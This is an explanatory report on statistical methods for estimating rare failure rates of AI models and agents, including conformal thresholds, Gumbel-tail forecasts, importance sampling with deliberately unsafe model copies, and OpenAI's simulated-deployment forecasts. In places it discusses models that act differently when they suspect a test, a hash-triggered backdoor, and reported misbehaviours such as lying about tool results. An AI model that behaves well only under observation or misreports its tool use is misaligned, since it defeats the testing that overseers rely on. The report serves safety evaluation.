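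In general, the analyst divides the inputs into classes and calculates

failure rate in use = sum over classes of (share of real use × failure rate in the test).

Suppose the company tests 5,000 clean-ups and 5,000 other tasks, and 50 of the clean-ups and five of the other tasks end in a wrongful deletion. The raw failure rate is 0.55%. If clean-ups make up 1% of real work, the weighted rate is 0.109%. If their share grows to 5%, the company can update the estimate to 0.145% without running a new test.

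The paper also proposes a full probability model of the operating conditions. For automatic trains, the model covers track types, weather, signals and people, as well as links between them, such as fewer pedestrians on rainy days. Testers can use it to draw test cases in realistic proportions or to reweight tests they already have. Ideally, they would keep subdividing the classes until every case in a class is equally likely to cause a failure, though the paper says this is hardly possible with realistic resources.

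Reweighting cannot correct for a class of tasks that the test left out. If 0.1% of real tasks involve password-protected archives and the test includes no such tasks, the agent might fail on all of them or on none. The overall failure rate could therefore be up to 0.1 percentage points higher than the 0.109% estimated from the tested classes, which is nearly double. Test results alone can support a claim of one failure in a million only if untested situations make up less than a millionth of real use.

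Classes with only a few tests are almost as much of a problem. If a class makes up 10% of real use but has only ten of the test tasks, a single failure in it adds one percentage point to the estimate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern when reweighting samples of model outputs. When the samples covered the target poorly, the estimates were usually far too low, but they were far too high if one rare failure happened to appear.

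### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The company can also use test results to decide when the agent should refuse a task or hand it to a person. Suppose the agent gives each clean-up a risk score from 0 to 100 and hands over every task that scores at or above a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer wrongful deletions but more work for staff.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for setting such a threshold. The company first collects a calibration set of n tasks whose outcomes it knows. It then picks the least cautious threshold for which

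(total loss on the calibration set + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss on one task and α is the target. The expected loss on the next task is then at most α. The rule works because it treats the next task as one more member of the set and assumes the worst about it. It requires that greater caution never increases the loss, and that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the calibration tasks and the new one would have been equally likely.

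Take 1,999 calibration tasks, a loss of 1 for each wrongful deletion, and a target of 1%. The rule allows at most 19 deletions, since (19 + 1)/2,000 is exactly 1%. The results might look like this:

| Hand over at a score of | Share handed over | Wrongful deletions by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2% | 41 |
| 60 | 5% | 27 |
| 50 | 8% | 18 |
| 40 | 13% | 11 |
| 20 | 30% | 4 |

The company should choose 50. But the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a true rate above 1%.

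*Learn Then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) limits how often that happens. For each threshold, the company tests the hypothesis that the true expected loss exceeds 1%, and the threshold passes if the test rejects that hypothesis. At 95% confidence, a threshold passes here with at most 12 deletions. Testing many thresholds raises the risk of false positives. One way to control this is to test them in an order fixed in advance, starting with the most cautious, and stop at the first that fails. Thresholds of 20 and 40 pass and 50 fails, so the company chooses 40. It hands over 13% of tasks instead of 8%, but the chance that calibration produces a threshold with a true rate above 1% is at most 5%. The method also works when greater caution sometimes increases the loss.

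Both methods still need data on rare failures. Under the first rule, a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration tasks, even if none of them ends in a failure. If the company measures losses in dollars, B becomes the largest possible loss. With a target of $5 per task, a maximum loss of $50,000 requires at least 9,999 tasks, and a maximum of $50 million requires about 10 million. Restricting which files the agent can reach lowers the maximum loss, so it also reduces the number of calibration tasks needed for the guarantee.

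The company may care more about its worst cases than about its average. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, is never more than

t + (average of the loss in excess of t) / 0.01

for any fixed amount t. Since this is an ordinary average apart from constants, the same methods can limit it, but dividing by 0.01 multiplies any error in the average by 100. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) develops a dedicated method for language models. It uses human ratings to calibrate an automatic scorer of harmful text, so that a chosen measure of the worst outputs stays below a limit with high confidence.

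These guarantees can fail in practice. The first calculation holds only if people catch every mistake in the tasks they receive. Suppose 60 of the 1,999 clean-ups would have gone wrong, and a threshold of 40 sends 49 of those to people. If they approve a fifth of the 49 by mistake, about ten more deletions go through, and the total rate rises to 1.04%, above the target.

The guarantee also limits only the average failure rate across all tasks, so a particular group's rate can exceed the limit. A client who provides 5% of the tasks could suffer wrongful deletions in 10% of them while everyone else suffers them in about 0.5%, and the average would still be about 1%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives a more serious example, in which a train's camera must miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned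 people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the camera roughly meets the requirement on average while failing it for half the population. Setting and testing a limit for each group addresses this problem but requires enough data on each. For a 1% target, the first rule needs at least 99 calibration tasks per group, even if none fails.

Exchangeability can fail too. Tasks from the same client are related, like questions from the same template, and a new client's tasks may be unlike any in the calibration set. After calibration, the company may update the agent, or users may learn which wording avoids a handover. The guarantee then no longer holds for the old threshold, and the company can't detect the change from the calibration set.

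### A certificate for regulators

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose making statistical limits of this kind a condition of release. They note that laws such as the EU's AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe but don't state an acceptable failure rate or a method of checking it. Under their proposal, a public authority would first set the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations it applies to. The developer would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass only if the bound was no higher than δ.

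The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which do not need access to the model's internals. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates the chance that the confidence exceeds a set level. gRoMA averages the result over many inputs and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average.

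On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where exact calculation is possible, RoMA's results were within 1% of the exact values. On language models with simulated typing errors, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, and in those cases the formal guarantee does not apply. The estimates were still close to the true values in the reported comparisons, for example 94.44% against 94.61%.

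Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system and aviation's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. They divide that limit among hazards such as glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. The example includes no measured failure rate, and the method appears unable to certify a rate that low. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. The zero-failure bound would require 4.6 billion images. Because a camera processes many images an hour, the limit per image would have to be even lower.

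Fitting a bell curve does not remove the difficulty, because a chance of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, far beyond the range where a few thousand altered copies could confirm the fit. gRoMA also starts only from images that the system classifies correctly, so the certificate does not cover pedestrians the system misses in the original image.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative, that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that a material change in conditions invalidates the certificate. They would require a new certificate after every material update. A regulator could combine the public choice of δ with the simpler tests above, since it does not depend on their tools. Even with Hoeffding's inequality, establishing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take only about 23,000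 independent test cases, provided that the measured rate was close to zero.

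## Controlled tests: measuring failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test

An ordinary test records each output as a failure or a success. Each query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single sampled output shows the behaviour of interest. The office agent can pass all 100 runs of two different requests, even if it would destroy the client's records once in 1,000 runs of the first and once in a billion runs of the second.

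Testers can sometimes measure this probability without seeing a failure. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. If a deletion command consists of three tokens with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 50%, the agent will issue it in one run in 10,000. A tester with access to the token probabilities can calculate this in one pass through the model. But the result covers only that exact command, and the agent could destroy the same records in many other ways.

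### Forecasting the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 study led by Anthropic researchers, uses the elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest ones in a much larger deployment. The method, called the Gumbel-tail forecast, has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
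2. Keep the ten highest scores, and pair each with the share of test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score goes with 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest with 1 in 100.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share on the other.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, and convert their scores back to probabilities with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

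Extreme value theory predicts the straight line if the largest scores follow a Gumbel distribution. The study supports this assumption with an analogy rather than a proof. Sampling more queries is a kind of search for the worst one, and other kinds of optimisation, such as training a model for longer, follow similar regular trends.

Suppose the company measures how likely the agent is to delete the wrong folder on each of 1,000 test requests. The tenth highest probability is 1 in 10,000, and the highest is 1 in 1,000. If the company ran each request once, it would very probably see no failure. A line through these two points gives the following forecast:

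| Rank of request | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.07 | 5.4% |

The study derives three measures of risk from such a line:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in deployment. For a month of 1,000,000 requests, the forecast is 5.4%.
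- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 2.1%, it is 1 in 100,000, or about ten requests a month.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one output is a failure when the model answers each query once. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Here it is over 90%, because the top 1% of requests alone should produce at least 2.5 wrongful deletions a month.

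The forecast is sensitive to the few points it uses. If the highest measured probability had been 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same calculation would have given a worst-query risk of 15%. Fitting all ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using queries that sought dangerous chemical and biological information. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word within it. They compared the method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mainly on ordinary queries.

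| Quantity forecast | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast, so it more often erred on the side of caution.

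If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average. A developer with only one test set cannot tell which group its forecast belongs to, and the method gives no error bar. For behaviour frequency, averaging the forecasts from many test sets halved the error, measured in orders of magnitude, but this requires many times more queries.

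In a smaller experiment, the researchers measured each query's elicitation probability as the share of repeated samples that contained the key word. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would produce such an answer in more than half of its runs. The researchers also tested whether differently worded instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal forecast.

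All these tests drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, and the deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. In real use, the queries can change as attackers adapt and clients find new uses for a product. Even without such changes, the forecast, like reweighting, cannot account for a kind of request that the test left out. If the agent always destroys files in an unusual archive format that appears in one request in 100,000, a forecast from a line fitted to 1,000 test requests will almost certainly miss these failures.

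### Importance sampling

Measuring an elicitation probability by repeated sampling is expensive when the probability is low. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing outputs from a different model that fails often, and then correcting for the difference. If P(y) is the probability that the original model produces output y, and Q(y) is the probability that the substitute does, the estimate from N outputs is

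(1/N) × sum over outputs of [P(y) / Q(y)] × f(y),

where f(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the output's weight. Failures that the substitute produces much more often than the original get a small weight.

Suppose that, on one particular request, the office agent can lose a client's records by deleting or overwriting them. The company can sample from two unsafe versions of the agent. For simplicity, each row of the table is one possible output.

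| Output | Original agent | Unsafe version A | Unsafe version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the records | 0.2 in 10,000 | 10% | 50% |
| Overwrites the records | 0.8 in 10,000 | 40% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Leaves the records intact | 99.99% | 50% | about 50% |

With version A, both kinds of failure have a weight of 0.0002. In 500 runs the company should see about 250 failures, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. This is correct, with a standard error of 4.5%. If the company had run the original agent 500 times, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failure. It would need about 5 million runs of the original agent to match the precision of version A.

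Version B also fails half the time, but almost always by deleting. A deletion has a weight of 0.00004, and an overwriting has a weight of 8. A test of 500 runs has a 99.5% chance of containing no overwriting, in which case the estimate is about one in 50,000, five times too low. If one overwriting appears, the estimate jumps to 1.6%, 160 times too high. The estimate is still correct on average across repeated tests, but nearly every individual test underestimates the risk.

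Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and warn that the usual diagnostics can miss it. These diagnostics measure how widely the weights vary, because wide variation would mean that a few outputs dominate the estimate. In a typical test with version B, every observed failure has the same weight, so the result looks ideal.

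Grading errors can distort the estimate even more. With either version, an output that leaves the records intact has a weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly flags one such output among 500, the error adds 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, which is 40 times the true failure rate.

### Sampling from deliberately unsafe models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful answers. They first showed that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without special tricks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it complied harmfully at least once with 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

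Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of the model with activation steering. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) on safe and unsafe examples, and added it to the activations while the model wrote. Adding too much of this difference produces answers that the original model would never give, so they also blended the unsafe version's token probabilities with the original's, or switched to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

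The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested with 20 leading questions. But the reference values came from only 10,000 ordinary samples. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear once on average in that many samples, and a single occurrence is compatible with any rate from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison is therefore much more reliable for more common failures.

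Small changes in wording greatly affected the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the next user asks for the same thing. Angell and colleagues could use 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70% well, but both groups included rewordings of the same few hundred requests.

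Yang and colleagues estimated much lower probabilities by training the unsafe version instead of steering it. Their method trains a copy of the model to fail more often and penalises it for moving too far from the original. This requires a surrogate, a signal that rises as the copy gets closer to failing, but no examples of the failure. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the surrogate could be the probability of issuing a delete command. Many of those commands would fail for lack of permission, which wastes samples but does not bias the result. A surrogate that omits a way to fail is much more dangerous. For the office agent, rewarding delete commands would produce something like version B, which almost never overwrites anything.

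The tests covered more than 300 rare events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. The two models tested had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. For single-word events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used for training. On the smaller model, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs. Most of the events were the appearance of particular words, chosen because their true probabilities can be calculated another way, and nobody can yet check such an estimate for an event like "the agent destroys the archive".

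### Extrapolating from an unsafe model to a safe one

In the post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) estimate rare failure rates by extrapolation, without using weights. A rollout is one sampled run of the model. They blend the original model with a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed, and measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at several mixing levels. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rises, so they extend the line to a share of 1. If the rate is 10% at a share of 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the line predicts one in 100,000 for the original model. If the curve flattens after 0.8, the true rate will be higher.

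Pernice and Aranguri took requests that one 4-billion-parameter model had refused 100 times out of 100, and tested how well each method could identify the ones the model would accept at least once in 100,000 runs. Their method sorted the requests as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts. This comparison does not test whether the estimated rates are accurate, because a method that made every rate 100 times too high would sort the requests equally well. Sorting is enough for deciding which requests to investigate, but a claim about expected losses requires accurate rates.

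Their result also does not show that the method beats Angell and colleagues' version of importance sampling, because the comparison used the model without refusals as the substitute and included none of the steering or blending that Angell and colleagues had tuned to reduce error.

### Estimating from the model's internals

All these methods need someone to produce the failure, at least in an altered model. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out a more ambitious aim, to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. The Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, is concerned about inputs too rare for any search to find and about models that behave well whenever they suspect a test. Once in a trillion times, such a model might still misjudge whether it is being tested, and a good enough estimate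 would reveal that possibility.

In the simplest example, a catastrophe happens only when 20 internal features of a model are active together. If each is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40. No test could confirm this number, but an analyst can calculate it by measuring how often each feature is active. The calculation can be badly wrong if the features are not independent. For example, if one input in a million activates all 20, the true probability is at least one in a million.

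A more general approach is to track the whole distribution of inputs through the network. The analyst approximates the first layer's activations with a simple distribution, such as a multidimensional bell curve, calculates how the next layer changes it, and repeats this up to the output. The approximation can be poor in the tail, where the rare failures lie, even if it is good for typical inputs. At the time of that proposal, the Alignment Research Center had not yet outperformed importance sampling with such methods.

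*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two groups of methods for estimating how often a small language model makes a particular token its top choice, given random inputs from set distributions. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. One group searched for inputs that triggered the event and reweighted them, which is importance sampling over inputs instead of outputs. The other extrapolated from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. Both groups beat ordinary sampling, and the search methods did best.

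Analysis can estimate the probability of a failure even when search cannot find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that misbehaves only when the hash of its input equals one particular value. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result, so no practical search will find an input that triggers the failure. Someone who understands the mechanism can still estimate the probability, because each possible hash value is about equally likely.

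*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no triggering input and so estimated the probability as exactly zero. The best earlier activation method, which recombines parts of different activations as if the parts were independent, tended to overestimate. The paper's own method breaks the event into stages. At each stage, it keeps the activations closest to triggering the event and generates variations on them. If a tenth of the activations pass each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million.

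This method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu treat their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a safety certificate, partly because the sampler can reach activations that no real text would produce.

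The Center moved to simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied plain layered networks with random weights. Their algorithm tracks the average, the spread and a measure of skew of the activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error under 30%. Sampling with that many samples would almost always return an estimate of zero. The algorithm outperformed the other methods until the probabilities were nearly 100 times lower.

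Trained networks are harder because training gives the weights a structure that the algorithm does not account for. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the algorithm to trained networks would require a record of how training shaped the weights. They conjecture that, given such a record, analysis can always match sampling. The talk *Low probability estimation* calls this the "matching sampling principle". Estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe remains a central part of the Alignment Research Center's plan, according to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. No result yet shows that analysis can do this for a model like the office agent's.

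### What each method can miss

| Method | Main assumption | How it can miss a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail forecast | The ten highest scores lie on the same line as the rarest queries | The test contains no query of the dangerous kind |
| Importance sampling over outputs | The unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original | The original's main route to failure is rare in the unsafe version |
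| Extrapolation between models | The trend continues all the way to the original model | The curve flattens near the original |
| Search over inputs | The search can find the inputs that matter | The trigger is too well hidden, and the estimate is zero |
| Estimation from internals | A simple description of the activations holds in the tail | Features that seem independent are active together |

The company's access to the model limits which methods it can use. Importance sampling requires the probabilities that both models assign to each output, and steering or retraining requires the weights. A company that rents its model from a developer may have neither. It can still measure elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling and fit the Gumbel line, but only if some requests fail often enough for the failures to appear in the samples.

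Even if the company could estimate the risk of each request perfectly, it would still have to choose which requests to test. Suppose one request in 10,000 has a 1% chance of destroying a client's records and all the others are safe. The overall failure probability is one in a million. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the company needs about 30,000 requests, 100 times fewer than the 3,000,000 tasks in an ordinary test. But at 500 runs per request, it would need 15 million runs, five times as many as the ordinary test. The company saves effort only if it can drop most requests after a few runs. If every request carried the same one in a million risk, a handful of requests would be enough, so the saving depends on how the risk is spread across the requests clients send.

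## Simulated deployment: predicting failure rates by replaying real use

A company that already runs an AI system has a ready supply of test tasks in the requests users sent to the old version. It can give the same requests to a new version before release and count the failures. The mix of tasks then matches recent use, and nobody has to guess which requests to include. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method at OpenAI on the models behind ChatGPT. It has five steps:

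1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for grading each kind, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
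5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The office company could replay a month of old tasks on copies of its clients' folders. If the new agent wrongly deleted a file in 30 of the 1,000,000 tasks, the company would forecast 30 wrongful deletions a month. A month after release, it could compare that forecast with the actual number.

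The method tests one reply at a time, so it misses failures that develop as the user and the new model respond to each other. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement. That result may not hold for an agent that destroys records only at the end of a long task.

### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They came from the versions of four successive models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, that reason before answering. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

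The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore could not influence the GPT-5.4 forecasts, but the final forecasts were not ready when OpenAI decided to release the model.

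The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with a file attached. Much of what they excluded resembles the office agent's work more closely than ordinary chat does.

### What the forecasts got right

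A developer may first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test on nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. The existing test uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the existing test did so in seven (54%).

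There were only thirteen cases, and three of the five that only the simulation got right concern extremist content. None of the models had produced such content in response to the difficult prompts, so the prediction from those prompts was no change, which the study counts as a miss. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times.

The forecast rates also followed the real ones, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs (1 would be a perfect straight line). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

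The correlation overstates how well the method forecasts, because some misbehaviours are always common and others always rare. A check on the study's published rates for GPT-5.4 found a correlation of 0.88 between the forecasts and the real rates. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts gave 0.87. The median error was a factor of 1.5 in both cases.

### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the guess that every rate stays the same. It did not. They scored each forecast p by how probable it made the observed count of K failures in N replies:

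score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time. An earlier calculation gave 0.20, but Williams and colleagues corrected it because the old rate of fabricated facts had been miscopied in a way that favoured the simulation.

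A few misbehaviours show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
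| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did well on the first two rows, predicting a threefold rise and a fall by more than half. Its worst failure is the last row, calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The five largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates when deciding whether to release a model.

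The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It had a smaller error than a guess of no change for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine whose rates changed less. A developer can't use this result to decide when to trust the method, because it learns only after the release which rates have changed. The comparison also favours the simulation, since a guess of no change is bound to do badly on the rates that changed most.

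The same graders labelled both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the results measure how well the simulation predicts what the graders will flag. If the graders always missed a type of failure, a forecast of zero for it would count as correct.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because users send different requests after the release, or because the simulation handles the same requests differently from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations.

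Suppose the office company forecasts 20 wrongful deletions per 100,000 tasks and then observes 60. It replays the new agent on the new tasks and gets 30. The change in tasks explains the increase from 20 to 30, a factor of 1.5. The increase from 30 to 60, a factor of 2, must come from the simulation, because the agent and the tasks are the same in the replay and in real use. The two factors multiply to give the full error, a factor of 3. They can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

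For GPT-5.4, the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation. Without simulation error, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the real product, a mismatch they have since fixed. A company can look for such errors before a release by replaying the old agent on tasks it has already done and comparing the results with the records of what it did.

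The factor of 2.5 measures the effect of the shift in conversations between two similar versions of one product. Williams and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence about larger changes, such as giving a model new tools. Rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, rather than those from a longer period as they did.

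### Simulated tools for agents

An agent's replies depend on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased agent on the live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools by writing a plausible response to each command the agent issued.

They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent. The tool simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources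 and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would mean the model could not tell them apart.

GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions, but this tested the simulator only with the model that had produced the original sessions. A new model may take a different route through the task, which makes the original session less useful to the simulator. The judge of realism was also based on GPT-5.4, and Williams and colleagues had tuned the simulator's instructions against that judge over eight rounds, so a more capable model might still tell simulated sessions from real ones.

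Testing the office agent on copies of the folders, wherever the company can make them, would give more reliable evidence than using responses invented by a simulator. If the simulator reports that a backup exists when the real one had failed, the test will record a permanent loss as a restorable one.

### The rarest failures it can detect

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The office agent loses client records in one in a million tasks, which is five times rarer, so a replay of 200,000 tasks has an 82% chance of containing no such loss.

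An unknown kind of misbehaviour has to occur at a higher rate to be discovered. When they searched GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit finds anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. To stay within that limit in about 700,000 conversations, a behaviour must have an expected count of 20, or a rate of about one in 35,000. The search found nothing new. Little evidence supports the assumption about the audit, since the only new misbehaviour in the period was calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1 and was fairly common. The audit would have caught it before release, but Williams and colleagues established this in retrospect.

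Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem of rare events. One answer is accelerated simulation, which uses importance sampling to make dangerous road situations much more common than in real driving. If a pedestrian steps out in front of a car once every 100,000 miles on real roads and once every 10 miles in the simulator, each resulting simulated crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future versions of their method.

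The office company could oversample folder clean-ups, which make up 1% of tasks and fail 90 times in a million. In a random sample of 1,000,000 tasks, it should expect 0.9 losses from clean-ups. If clean-ups make up half of the sample, it should expect 45. Weighting each of those losses by 1/50 gives the same estimate with far less noise. But users request only 10,000 clean-ups a month, so collecting 500,000 distinct ones would take more than four years. A driving simulator can generate new pedestrians at will, but the office company would have to repeat old clean-ups or invent new ones, and invented ones may not fail as often as real ones.

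### When the model recognises the test

If a model recognises a test and behaves differently in it, the measured failure rate will not hold in real use. Suppose the office agent wrongly deletes files at a rate p when it takes a task to be real, and at a rate f × p when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share q of the test tasks, the measured rate is

p × (1 − q + qf).

With q = 0.96 and f = 0.1, the test measures a failure rate of 0.136p, so the real rate is about seven times the measured one, provided the agent never suspects a test in real use. Running more test tasks narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct this underestimate.

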